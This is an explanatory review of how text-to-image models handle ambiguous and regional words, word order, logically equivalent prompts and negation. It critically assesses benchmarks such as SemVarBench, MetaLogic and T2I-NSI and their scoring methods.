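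The 80% rate comes from prompts chosen to bring out the problem, so it doesn't apply to ordinary requests. Without added context, only "bass" and "date" showed both meanings. More specific wording usually prevented the error. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal. DALL-E Mini drew only the more common meaning, and Stable Diffusion seemed to show both meanings less often than DALL-E 2. Rassin and colleagues suspect that these weaker models looked better only because they followed prompts less closely.

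The unwanted meaning could also affect another object in the image. When a prompt described a seal opening a letter, the letter was usually sealed. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both a bird and a construction crane, even though it didn't contain the word "crane". The word's spelling can't explain that mix-up, so at least some of the confusion must arise after the model has combined the words into a meaning.

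*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) tested 11 diffusion models for the same fault and found that having a language model expand the prompt reduces it. Expansion also helped when translation into English had created the ambiguity, as can happen with the German words *Kranich* (the bird) and *Kran* (the machine), which both become "crane". Expansion can only help if the language model picks the right meaning, and it picked the wrong one for "blur".

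### How often a concept appears in training

The obvious explanation for trouble with rare words is that the models had too few examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, and counted how often each one appeared in five training collections of up to 400 million captioned images. They counted an image only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it, because captions often mention things the picture doesn't show.

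They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. For CLIP, the relationship was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of matching images)

The constants *a* and *b* are fixed for a given model and training collection, and *b* is the gain from ten times as many images. The table shows how accurately two CLIP models of the same design classified images of rarer and more common concepts. One model was trained on CC-12M, which has about 12 million images, and the other on LAION-400M.

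| Matching training images | CC-12M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

With CC-12M, accuracy rises by 31.5 points over three tenfold increases in the number of images, or about 10.5 points per increase. A concept with 50 images would therefore need 450 more to gain 10.5 points, another 4,500 to gain the same again, and another 45,000 after that. With LAION-400M, each tenfold increase adds only about 6 points, though accuracy starts much higher.

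The top row shows that the counts are rough. With LAION-400M, concepts that apparently never occur do as well as those with up to ten images. The tagger misses some pictures, and a model may also recognise an unfamiliar bird because it resembles others.

Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern after removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and also with a collection of entirely synthetic images and captions. But rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. The 290 rare concepts in their follow-up test, Let It Wag!, include many bird species and aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart even after seeing many pictures. Accuracy also dipped for some of the most common concepts in the two smallest collections. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this partly to words with several meanings, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly".

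### Weaker evidence for image generation

The classification results concern CLIP's ability to recognise things, and the evidence on how well text-to-image models draw them is much weaker. The main result for these models uses an aesthetic score, which measures how attractive a picture is rather than whether it shows the right thing. CLIPScore gave a similar trend, but existing human ratings were inconsistent.

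Udandarao and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw portraits of 360 public figures, and six volunteers compared the portraits with photographs. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of how often the person's name appeared in captions. The researchers also used generated images of the 25 rarest and the 25 most common concepts in Let It Wag! to search a gallery of real photographs. The top result was correct 8 to 13 percentage points more often for the common concepts, depending on the image model. Both results are consistent with the CLIP data, but neither can establish that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of frequency for objects in general.

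Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found something more like a threshold. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 400 names in each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. For each name, they generated 1,000 images and measured how similar these were to the training images. Similarity jumped once a name had between 112 and 527 training images, depending on the group and the model. The relationship could still be gradual, because a program designed to find jumps can find one in a steady slope. But when people rated portraits of 40 celebrities, their judgments agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

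Stable Diffusion drew Thandiwe Newton recognisably even though only 172 images used that name, well below the threshold for celebrities. A further 12,177 images used the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the encoder gave the two names almost the same vector. A model can therefore use what it learned from a common name to draw a rare one, if the encoder treats them as equivalent. "Brinjal" gets no such help from its spelling, which is nothing like "eggplant".

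Later work has also weakened the link between frequency and recognition. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that CLIP's accuracy depends less on frequency as the training collection grows. They looked at 29 classes of object that appeared fewer than ten times in a collection of 15 million images. CLIP reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them, including 100% on one that appeared three times. Rare classes still did worse on average, so frequency is a reasonable guide to a large group of words but a poor one to any single word. (How often words occur together matters as well, as Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, argue.)

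### A common object with a rare name

For regional words, the frequency of the object isn't the main problem. The models have trained on plenty of eggplants, but under another name. Zhou and colleagues measured this imbalance in LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion captioned images. For words with only one meaning, they calculated:

regional share = uses of the regional word / (uses of the regional word + uses of the American word)

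If captions contained "brinjal" 30 times and "eggplant" 970 times, the share for "brinjal" would be 3%. For words that also have a standard meaning, they read examples and recorded how often the writer intended the regional meaning. The last column below gives the VQAScore drop on short prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, chosen because one of its text encoders was trained on LAION data.

| Dialect | Regional share | Regional meaning intended | Drop |
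|---|---|---|---|
| British | 37% | 26% | 8.0% |
| African American | 9% | 3% | 23.4% |
| Singaporean | 7% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Indian | 3% | 0% | 38.7% |
| Chicano | 1% | 0% | 41.2% |

The drop is larger for dialects with rarer words, apart from a small reversal between African American and Singaporean English. Five averages are too few to prove that rarity is the cause, but they are consistent with it. The zeros also help to explain "whip" and "blur", because a model can hardly learn a meaning that almost never appears with the word.

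An experiment with much simpler pictures supports the idea that a model can learn to draw something and still fail to produce it when prompted with its name. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small models on coloured shapes and made some of them rare or left them out of the captions. Prompts soon became unreliable, but the researchers could often still get the right picture by adding a suitable vector to the encoder's output or to a layer inside the image model.

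### Teaching the encoder new words

If the image model can already draw an eggplant, it should be enough to give "brinjal" the right vector. Zhou and colleagues did this by retraining the text encoder, much as LEAF does for misspellings. For each pair of prompts, training reduces this quantity:

loss = 1 − similarity of new encoder (regional prompt) and original encoder (American prompt)

This alone did a lot of harm, because the encoder also lost the standard meanings of words like "whip". So the researchers added two further penalties. One keeps the encoder's vectors unchanged for prompts that use an ambiguous word in its standard sense. The other compares ordinary captions with a fixed set of images and discourages changes in which images each caption matches. The table gives VQAScores for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

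| Method | Regional prompts | Ambiguous words, standard meaning | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.8 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Translation by GPT-5 | 64.6 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| Retraining the image model | 60.9 | 52.1 | 65.0 |
| Retraining the encoder, regional words only | 78.0 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| Retraining the encoder, with both penalties | 77.7 | 71.2 | 74.8 |

The full method raised scores on regional prompts almost to the level of American ones, but lowered scores by 1.7 points on ambiguous words and 0.7 on COCO captions. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The method also raised the average score on regional prompts from 62.5 to 86.0 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 51.6 to 75.0 for Wan 2.1, while COCO scores fell by less than a point for both.

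The decline in performance on ordinary prompts is less certain than these decimals suggest, because the COCO test used only 50 captions, from the same collection that supplied the images and captions for the second penalty. The benefit may also be narrower than it looks. Zhou and colleagues trained on 80% of their prompts and tested on another 10%, and an encoder can hardly learn what "brinjal" means without an example. Such a large improvement therefore suggests that many of the test words also appeared in training. If so, the method teaches the encoder individual words, and it would probably do little for a regional word missing from the training prompts.

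## Prompts that depend on word order and logic

"A cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" contain the same common words, so the model has to use their order to work out which animal is chasing the other. But changing the order doesn't always change the scene. "A dog and a cat" describes the same thing as "a cat and a dog", and in "a mouse being chased by a cat", the cat is still chasing the mouse even though the nouns have changed places.

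Testers need both edits that change a prompt's meaning and edits that preserve it. A model that ignored word order would score perfectly on the meaning-preserving edits, because it would treat "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat" as the same prompt. A model that rearranged the picture after any change of wording would do well on a test that only checked whether reordering made a difference.

### One score for both tests

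*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines the two tests in a benchmark called SemVarBench. Each item has three sentences: an original, a swapped version with a different meaning, and a reworded version with the same meaning. The sentence patterns came from 171 caption pairs in Winoground, an earlier test of matching pictures to captions made of the same words. GPT-3.5 filled the patterns with new words, and 15 annotators and three experts checked the results and approved 11,454 items. The test set consists of 684 difficult items from that group.

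The image model draws one picture for each sentence. A VLM judge then scores how well a picture matches a sentence, with up to 50 points for the objects and 50 for the relations between them, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. The judge also scores pictures against the other sentences in the item, which makes it possible to measure how much the content changed between two pictures:

change(A, B) = |*S*(A, image B) − *S*(A, image A)| + |*S*(B, image B) − *S*(B, image A)|

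Here *S*(A, image B) is the match between sentence A and the picture drawn from sentence B. The final score is the change that comes with a new meaning minus the change that comes with new wording alone:

effect score = change(original, swapped) − change(original, reworded)

In the example of the cat chasing the mouse, a perfect judge would give a score of 1 to a picture with both animals in the right roles and 0.5 to one with the roles reversed. If the model draws all three sentences correctly, the change from original to swapped is |0.5 − 1| + |1 − 0.5| = 1. The change from original to reworded is |1 − 1| + |1 − 1| = 0, so the effect score is 1. The table compares this model with three imaginary ones that make systematic mistakes.

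| What the model draws | Change, swapped | Change, reworded | Effect score | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right roles every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A cat chasing a mouse every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| The first-named animal chasing the other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| The wrong roles every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A model that always draws the cat doing the chasing gets a fairly high average match, because two of the three sentences describe that scene. The effect score detects this failure, as well as that of a model that follows the order of the nouns but ignores the grammar. The average match is still necessary, as the last row shows, because the effect score measures whether the pictures change at the right times, not whether they are correct.

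### How the models of 2024 did

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the judge, and small discrepancies in the subtraction are due to rounding:

| Model | Change, swapped | Change, reworded | Effect score | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
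| DALL-E 3 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The best models' average match is about 0.8, no higher than that of the hypothetical model that always draws the cat as the chaser. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing a prompt's meaning altered the images hardly more than paraphrasing it did.

An effect score of 0.20 sounds close to total failure, but the scale is harsh on models that are right most of the time. Suppose a model always draws both animals and gets the roles right with probability *p*, independently for each picture. The original and swapped pictures differ when it gets both right or both wrong, and the original and reworded pictures differ when it gets exactly one right. The average effect score is then:

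*p*² + (1 − *p*)² − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

A model that guesses scores 0, one that is right 72% of the time scores 0.19, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.64. The real test is more complicated than this, but a score of 0.20 is compatible with a model that usually gets the roles right.

Zhu and colleagues interpret large changes between the original and reworded pictures as overreaction to harmless rewording. But they generated only one image per sentence, so some of that change must be chance variation between images, as the formula also shows. The subtraction largely removes this problem from the effect score, but not from the separate columns.

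Two other choices pushed the scores down. The test set consists of items on which strong models, including DALL-E 3, had already scored poorly, so it doesn't represent ordinary prompts. Some items also can't reach a score of 1. In one source pair, a dog uses a wheelchair next to a person, and after the swap the person uses the wheelchair next to the dog. The dog and the person are next to each other in both versions, so only one of the two relations changes.

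Scores also depend on which model judges the images. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the scores of the two best models fell from 0.20 to 0.09 and 0.10 on the same images. Judges can also mix up who is acting on whom. *ROLECUE* (2026) examines this weakness with 192 pictures in which a person in red does something to a person in blue, or the reverse.

Many models scored above 0.4 on swapped colours, but scores in most other categories stayed below 0.1. Ideogram 2 scored 0.19 on attributes such as colour and material, 0.13 on comparisons such as which of two things is taller, and 0.07 on relations such as who is chasing whom.

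### Why training on one test can backfire

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve Stable Diffusion XL by training it further on the best pictures it had made from the training items. This worked for colours. After they trained the image model, the change for swapped sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.38, the change for reworded ones fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and the effect score rose from 0.08 to 0.18.

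For sentences about height, by contrast, training the text encoder to prefer matching pictures over mismatched ones lowered the effect score from 0.10 to −0.13. The change for swapped sentences rose from 0.34 to 0.40, which would count as an improvement on a benchmark that contained only those sentences, but the change for reworded sentences rose more, from 0.23 to 0.53.

Models may get relations wrong because cats chase mice in far more training pictures than mice chase cats. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on 80 pictures of a cat chasing a dog and 80 of a dog chasing a cat, then asked it for pictures of other pairs. With a mouse and a cat, only 3 of 30 pictures were correct in each direction. With a bull and a man, 4 of 30 were correct in one direction and 5 of 30 in the other. They conclude that the problem lies in how the model handles relations rather than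 in unbalanced data. That conclusion is too strong, because 160 pictures of one pair of animals may have been too few to teach the model "chasing" in general.

### Logically equivalent prompts

Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLogic*, focused on rewordings that preserve a prompt's meaning. They adapted metamorphic testing, a software-testing technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, a program that calculates sines should return the same value for *x* and π − *x*, so a tester who gets two different values has found a bug, even without knowing the correct value. Similarly, two logically equivalent prompts should produce pictures with the same content, and a tester can compare them without a reference image.

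For each pair, the object detector Florence-2 identifies what the two pictures contain. The pictures count as a mismatch if they differ in the kinds or number of objects, or in their arrangement when the prompts specify one. The test covered five laws of logic and used 1,600 images from FLUX.1 dev and DALL-E 3. The examples below illustrate the laws, and the rates combine both models.

| Law | One wording | Equivalent wording | Mismatches |
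|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | "There is a cat with either a dog or an apple" | "There is a cat with a dog or a cat with an apple" | 86% |
| Associative | "There is both a cat and a dog, along with an apple" | "There is a cat, along with both a dog and an apple" | 73% |
| De Morgan | "There isn't a cat or a dog" | "There isn't a cat and there isn't a dog" | 59% |
| Commutative | "There is a cat and a dog" | "There is a dog and a cat" | 54% |
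| Complement | "It is not true that there is not a cat" | "There is a cat" | 52% |

Overall, 59% of FLUX.1 dev's pairs and 71% of DALL-E 3's were mismatches. Several features of the test make these rates doubtful evidence that the models usually fail to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing.

**The prompts are often not natural English.** The method needs prompts with only one correct picture, and a request for a cat or a dog has more than one, so Shen and colleagues replaced the simple alternatives with choices between identical things. One distributive prompt describes a cat with either both a dog and an apple or both an apple and a dog. Another gives a choice between one group of three objects and "both" of two further groups, which a reasonable person could read as a request for six objects. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such constructions may have distorted the distributive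 results. In 8% of cases the models wrote text in the picture, sometimes repeating the prompt, which is a common response to input that doesn't resemble a caption.

**Mismatched pictures can both be correct.** The De Morgan prompts begin with phrases like "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog". Once the negatives cancel, all four versions describe a cat or a dog (in some versions, with a position for each), so a picture of the cat alone, the dog alone, or both is correct. A perfect model that produced these three at random would have mismatches in two-thirds of pairs, more than the 59% that the real models had. The mismatch rate is therefore almost useless for judging how well the models handle De Morgan's law.

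The counting prompts may have a more basic fault. The printed template pairs one cat and two dogs with two cats and one dog, which are different requests. This may be a misprint, because an example elsewhere in the paper is correct. If the prompts were generated from the template as printed, a perfect model would fail every pair in which the number is two or more.

**The comparison has no baseline for chance.** Each prompt produced one image, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often two images from the same prompt would disagree. If a model draws exactly one cat and one dog 80% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will give one right and one wrong image 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Random errors such as extra apples or a missing dog can therefore account for many mismatches without any failure of logic.

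Fixing the seed does not fully solve this problem. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested six models and found that generating images in batches changed nearly every output, even with the same prompt and seed. The type of graphics processor and the numerical precision could also change the image. A fair test would also run one prompt twice under the same conditions as the equivalent pair, then subtract the mismatch rate of the repeated prompt from that of the pair.

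The comparison between models is also less reliable than it looks. Shen and colleagues added an instruction to stop DALL-E 3 from rewriting prompts, but it may not always have worked. Florence-2 was correct on roughly 90% of the mismatches they checked by hand, but they didn't check how many mismatches it missed.

Some findings hold up better against these objections than the headline rates do. On "and" prompts without positions, FLUX.1 dev's mismatch rate was only 21%, so much of the average comes from prompts with "or" or with positions. The rate for prompts with positions averaged 63% for top and bottom and reached 85% for left and right. Many of these prompts are nearly ordinary English with one correct arrangement, such as a cat on the right and a dog on the left. Shen and colleagues were surprised that left and right caused more trouble than top and bottom, and a later study suggests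 a reason.

### The first-named thing goes on the left

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, gave nine models prompts that mention two things without saying where they should go, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". Either arrangement is correct, but a model that doesn't take word order as an instruction should produce both about equally often. They measured the imbalance:

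imbalance = 100 × |left − right| / (left + right)

Here "left" and "right" are the numbers of images with the first-named thing on each side. A score of 81 means it was on the same side in 90.5% of the images.

In another 400 cases, the real world determines the correct layout. For example, the 9 on a clock face is to the left of the 3, whichever number the prompt mentions first. Each case has one prompt whose word order matches that layout and one whose word order conflicts with it.

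| Model | Imbalance | Correct, order agrees | Correct, order conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 52.6 | 83.3% | 23.6% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 88.8 | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 81.8% | 28.2% |
| Midjourney v7 | 86.8 | 90.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 79.5% | 15.3% |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 93.2% | 17.6% |

A model that put the first-named thing on the left 85% of the time, regardless of how clocks are laid out, would score 85% when the word order agrees with the correct layout and 15% when it conflicts, for a total of 100%. The totals for the nine real models range from 95% to 112%, so the correct layout had little effect on where they put things.

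This complicates the common claim that image models treat a prompt as an unordered bag of words. These models clearly respond to order, but they use it as a layout instruction even when it isn't one. The habit could also explain the left–right mismatches in *MetaLogic*. "A cat on the right and a dog on the left" names the right-hand animal first, so the habit works against the instruction, and the equivalent prompt with the dog first has no such conflict. Top and bottom are free of this particular problem. (Zhang and colleagues didn't test explicit positions, so this remains a guess.)

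The habit probably comes from captions. In two large collections of web images, 89.2% and 87.2% of suitable captions named the item on the left first. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by further training two models on 2,000 caption–image pairs that included mirror images with unchanged captions. Qwen-Image's imbalance fell from 91.6 to 50.8, and its accuracy on conflicting prompts rose from 28.2% to 57.7%. Accuracy on agreeing prompts also rose slightly, so the habit had been overriding some of what the model had already learned about correct layouts.

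The model settles the layout very early in generation. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the two names after the first denoising step in FLUX.1 dev, about a quarter of the images followed the new order. After the fifth step, only about 2% did. They also reduced the tendency without training by starting from a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and introducing "a man and a woman" a couple of steps later.

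### What the image model takes from the encoder

If a model gets the roles wrong, the text encoder may have failed to represent them, or the image model may have failed to use what it received. The encoders certainly have weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues found that encoders tended to give the swapped sentence a vector closer to the original's than the reworded sentence's, presumably because the swapped one looks more like it. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes the opposite failure. Exchanging the first two sentences of a detailed caption made all four CLIP-style encoders in the test worse at matching it to its image, although the facts in the caption were the same. (Some of the reordered captions may have read oddly, for example if a pronoun came before its noun.)

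But better encoders don't guarantee better pictures. In Zhu and colleagues' test, FLUX.1 had a higher effect score than PixArt and Kolors, even though their encoders separated the sentences more clearly.

Spingarn and colleagues investigated the division of labour by removing context from the encoder's vectors. For "cube" in "a red cube", they ran the encoder on many unrelated sentences containing "cube" and averaged the vectors for that word. What the sentences have in common survives the averaging, and the rest mostly cancels out. They made three versions:

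- **Tokens only.** The average for each token covers all kinds of sentences and positions.
- **Words only.** For a word that the tokenizer splits, the average covers only sentences in which the pieces form that word, so "housework" and "workhouse" stay distinct.
- **Words with positions.** The average covers only sentences in which the word also stands at the same place as in the prompt. The vector then indicates, for example, that "red" is the second token, but not what it describes.

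They gave these vectors to unmodified image models and used a VLM judge, Gemma-3, to compare the images with those generated from the full vectors. When the vectors included word positions, the diffusion transformers Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein could distinguish prompts made of the same words, such as "the white box on the black box" and "the black box on the white box". No vector contained the relation between the boxes, so the models must have derived it from the words and their positions.

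Spingarn and colleagues conclude that words with positions are "sufficient" to guide generation and give results on a par with the full vectors. Their figures support a weaker claim. The judge rated the pictures from stripped vectors as no worse in about 65% of comparisons for most models and benchmarks, while it rated the pictures from full vectors as no worse in usually 70% to 90%. If the two kinds of vector were equally good, the two rates would be the same.

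Both rates also include ties, and the judge's instructions counted two poor images as a tie. The verdicts themselves are more informative:

| Model and benchmark | Stripped vectors better | No clear preference | Full vectors better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, DrawBench | 27.6% | 35.1% | 37.2% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell, DrawBench | 21.0% | 34.9% | 44.1% |
| FLUX.2 Klein, DrawBench | 14.8% | 39.2% | 46.0% |
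| Stable Diffusion 3, GenEval | 26.5% | 42.1% | 31.4% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell, GenEval | 18.4% | 55.3% | 26.4% |
| FLUX.2 Klein, GenEval | 3.1% | 63.8% | 33.1% |

On DrawBench, the judge preferred the full vectors three times as often as the stripped ones for FLUX.2 Klein, but only slightly more often for Stable Diffusion 3. The scores from GenEval's own grader followed a similar pattern. Stripping the vectors lowered FLUX.2's overall score from 82.3 to 71.3 and its score on two-object prompts from 92.7 to 58.9, while Stable Diffusion 3's overall score fell only from 66.0 to 63.9 and FLUX.1's barely changed. FLUX.2 is the newest of the three and the only one with a large language model as its encoder, so newer image models may rely on context more than older ones, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

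The stripped vectors did even less well on a benchmark of long, detailed descriptions, where they matched or beat the full vectors in 57.0% of comparisons for FLUX.1, 47.2% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 41.5% for FLUX.2. In a small study, 25 people compared images for 30 prompts from each of DrawBench and GenEval, and in most comparisons they judged neither image clearly better. They preferred the full vectors more often than the stripped ones, by 20% to 16% on DrawBench and 25% to 14% on GenEval.

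Without position information, a prompt and its reordered version become the same collection of vectors. Yet in the same experiment, Stable Diffusion 3's pictures on GenEval were no worse in 68.7% of comparisons without positions and 68.6% with them. Most GenEval prompts evidently don't depend on word order, at least for that model, so a high GenEval score is weak evidence that a model can handle word order.

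### Why older models failed with stripped vectors

Older U-Net models failed almost completely on DrawBench with the position-tagged vectors. Their pictures were at least as good in only 0.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL. Spingarn and colleagues argue that U-Nets depend on the encoder to interpret the sentence, while transformers can do much of this themselves.

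The loss of relations between words may not fully explain this failure. A model that lacked only those relations should still manage the simplest prompts, but these models' pictures were unrelated to the prompts. The averaged vectors may have been so unlike the ones in the U-Nets' training that the U-Nets couldn't use them.

In a smaller but fairer comparison, Spingarn and colleagues trained a U-Net and a transformer of the same size, with the same T5 encoder, on 10,000 simple pictures of coloured shapes with captions like "a red circle left of a blue square". With stripped vectors, the transformer's pictures were no worse in 67.56% of comparisons, and the U-Net's in 26.27%. The design of the image model therefore seems to matter, but much less than the older models' near-zero scores suggest.

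### Newer systems

The models tested in SemVarBench and *MetaLogic* date from 2024 or earlier, and most newer results come from benchmarks without paired prompts. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), Nano Banana Pro scored 83.4 on prompts with several relations and 90.8 on prompts that require logical reasoning. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 76.9 and 62.2, and Qwen-Image-2512, an open model, scored 71.9 and 42.7. The leading commercial systems have clearly improved, and their lead over open models is much wider on logic than on relations. But without a swapped version of each prompt, nobody can tell how many of the relations the models got right were just the usual ones.

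Prompt rewriting can help to some extent. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a deliberately difficult benchmark, reports that rewriting by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's score under strict marking from 14.9 to 33.0. The gain was very small on spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, where the image model still has to put everything in the right place, however plainly the prompt describes the scene. A weaker rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no overall improvement.

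Models can also go wrong when a prompt mentions something that shouldn't be in the picture, such as the mouse in "as quiet as a mouse" or the dog that a boy wishes he had. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) documents that image models often draw these figurative or imagined things. In two examples with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, two different prompt rewriters kept the misleading words, and the unwanted things still appeared in the pictures.

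## Prompts that say what to leave out

Training captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture, so they contain few negations. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that only 0.704% of captions in LAION-400M contain one, and many of those have little to do with what the picture shows. Almost every caption that mentions a lamp therefore trains the image model to draw one. The prompt "a desk without a lamp" also mentions a lamp, and only the word "without" indicates that the model should leave it out.

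Leaving an unwanted object out of the prompt, such as asking for "a desk" to avoid a lamp, fails when the model usually adds that object. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bread, which models reliably leave out of a room but often draw when asked for "a bakery without bread".

### The negative-prompt field

Some tools have a second text box, the negative prompt, for things that should not appear. The user types "a desk" in the main box and "lamp" in the other. The sampling program then uses the negative prompt in classifier-free guidance in place of an empty one. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the formula in this form:

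guided estimate = estimate for prompt + φ × (estimate for prompt − estimate for negative prompt)

Here φ is the guidance strength. If the estimate for one pixel is 0.5 for "a desk" and 0.6 for "lamp", a strength of 3 gives 0.5 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.2, which moves the pixel's value away from the estimate for "lamp".

The subtraction replaces the word "without", so the model doesn't have to interpret a negation, but someone first has to enter the unwanted word in the negative prompt field. Good results with a negative prompt therefore don't show that a model can follow a negated sentence. Researchers are still improving the technique. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), for example, adds a small classifier and resampling to existing methods, which improved the trade-off between avoiding unwanted content and preserving image quality.

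### Comparing a prompt with its negation

The largest test of negated sentences is T2I-NSI, from November 2026. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, had a language model write 759,869 pairs of prompts about 5,082 objects. Each pair has a positive and a negated version, and the negation takes one of three forms:

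- **A word with the opposite meaning**, as in "the tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing".
- **A prefix or suffix**, as in "an uncovered fish tank".
- **Grammar**, as in "there is not an ambulance on the road".

The negated part can be an object, an attribute, a relation such as "on the table", or a more complex combination. Three open models generated images for about 152,000 of the prompt pairs, using the same seed for both prompts in a pair. Three commercial systems generated images for smaller samples of 228 to 1,200 pairs.

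Three automatic graders then rate how clearly the concept appears in each picture, from 0 to 1. They are CLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions, and an object detector. All three receive only the positive description, such as "lit lamp", so they don't have to interpret a negation themselves. The score uses the median of the three ratings:

sensitivity = presence under the positive prompt − presence under the negated prompt

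Suppose a model draws a lamp when asked for one and omits it when told to. The ratings might be as follows:

| Grader | "A desk with a lamp" | "A desk without a lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Object detector | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. A model that drew the same picture both times would score 0. Because a model that never draws lamps would also score 0, Gautam and colleagues sort the pairs into categories as well:

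| Category | Presence, positive prompt | Presence, negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.7 or more | 0.3 or less |
| Always present | 0.7 or more | 0.7 or more |
| Partly suppressed | 0.7 or more | Between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Always absent | 0.3 or less | 0.3 or less |
| Inverted | 0.3 or less | 0.7 or more |
| Weakly rendered | Below 0.7, with no other label | Any |

The results look dismal:

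| Model | Sensitivity | Success | Always present | Partly suppressed | Weakly rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.038 | 0.3% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 0.1% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.020 | 0.03% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1.6% | 11.4% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.090 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 71.4% |
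| Midjourney v7, grammatical negation only | 0.027 | 0% | 19.3% | 13.2% | 67.5% |

### What the low scores mean

A grading error can lower the sensitivity even when a model obeys a negation, so a sensitivity of 0.09 doesn't mean that the model obeys 9% of negations. Most of CLIP's ratings fell between 0.58 and 0.63, whatever the picture showed. When one of the other two graders rates a concept high and the other rates it low, CLIP's rating of about 0.6 becomes the median. In the lamp example, if the detector mistook a vase for a lamp in the second picture and gave it 0.80, the median would rise from 0.15 to 0.60 and the sensitivity would fall to 0.25, even though the lamp was gone.

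This probably happened often. The question-answering model's ratings were 0.09 to 0.16 lower on average for the negated pictures than for the positive ones, while the detector's ratings hardly changed. Taking the median discards much of the difference in the question-answering model's ratings, so even an excellent image model could score far below 1.

The "weakly rendered" label has the same cause. CLIP's score almost never reaches 0.7, so a concept counts as clearly present only if both other graders mark it that way. The label therefore doesn't mean that the object was faint or missing.

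Gautam and colleagues checked the automatic labels with nine people, who rated the concepts without seeing the prompts. On 300 representative pairs, each rendered by both FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image-2512, the human ratings put 59.8% of cases in the "always present" category, including 283 of the 502 that the graders had called weakly rendered or partly suppressed. The models thus ignored the negation much more often than the table suggests. But they also succeeded more often, in 6.2% of cases by human rating compared with 0.5% by the automatic labels.

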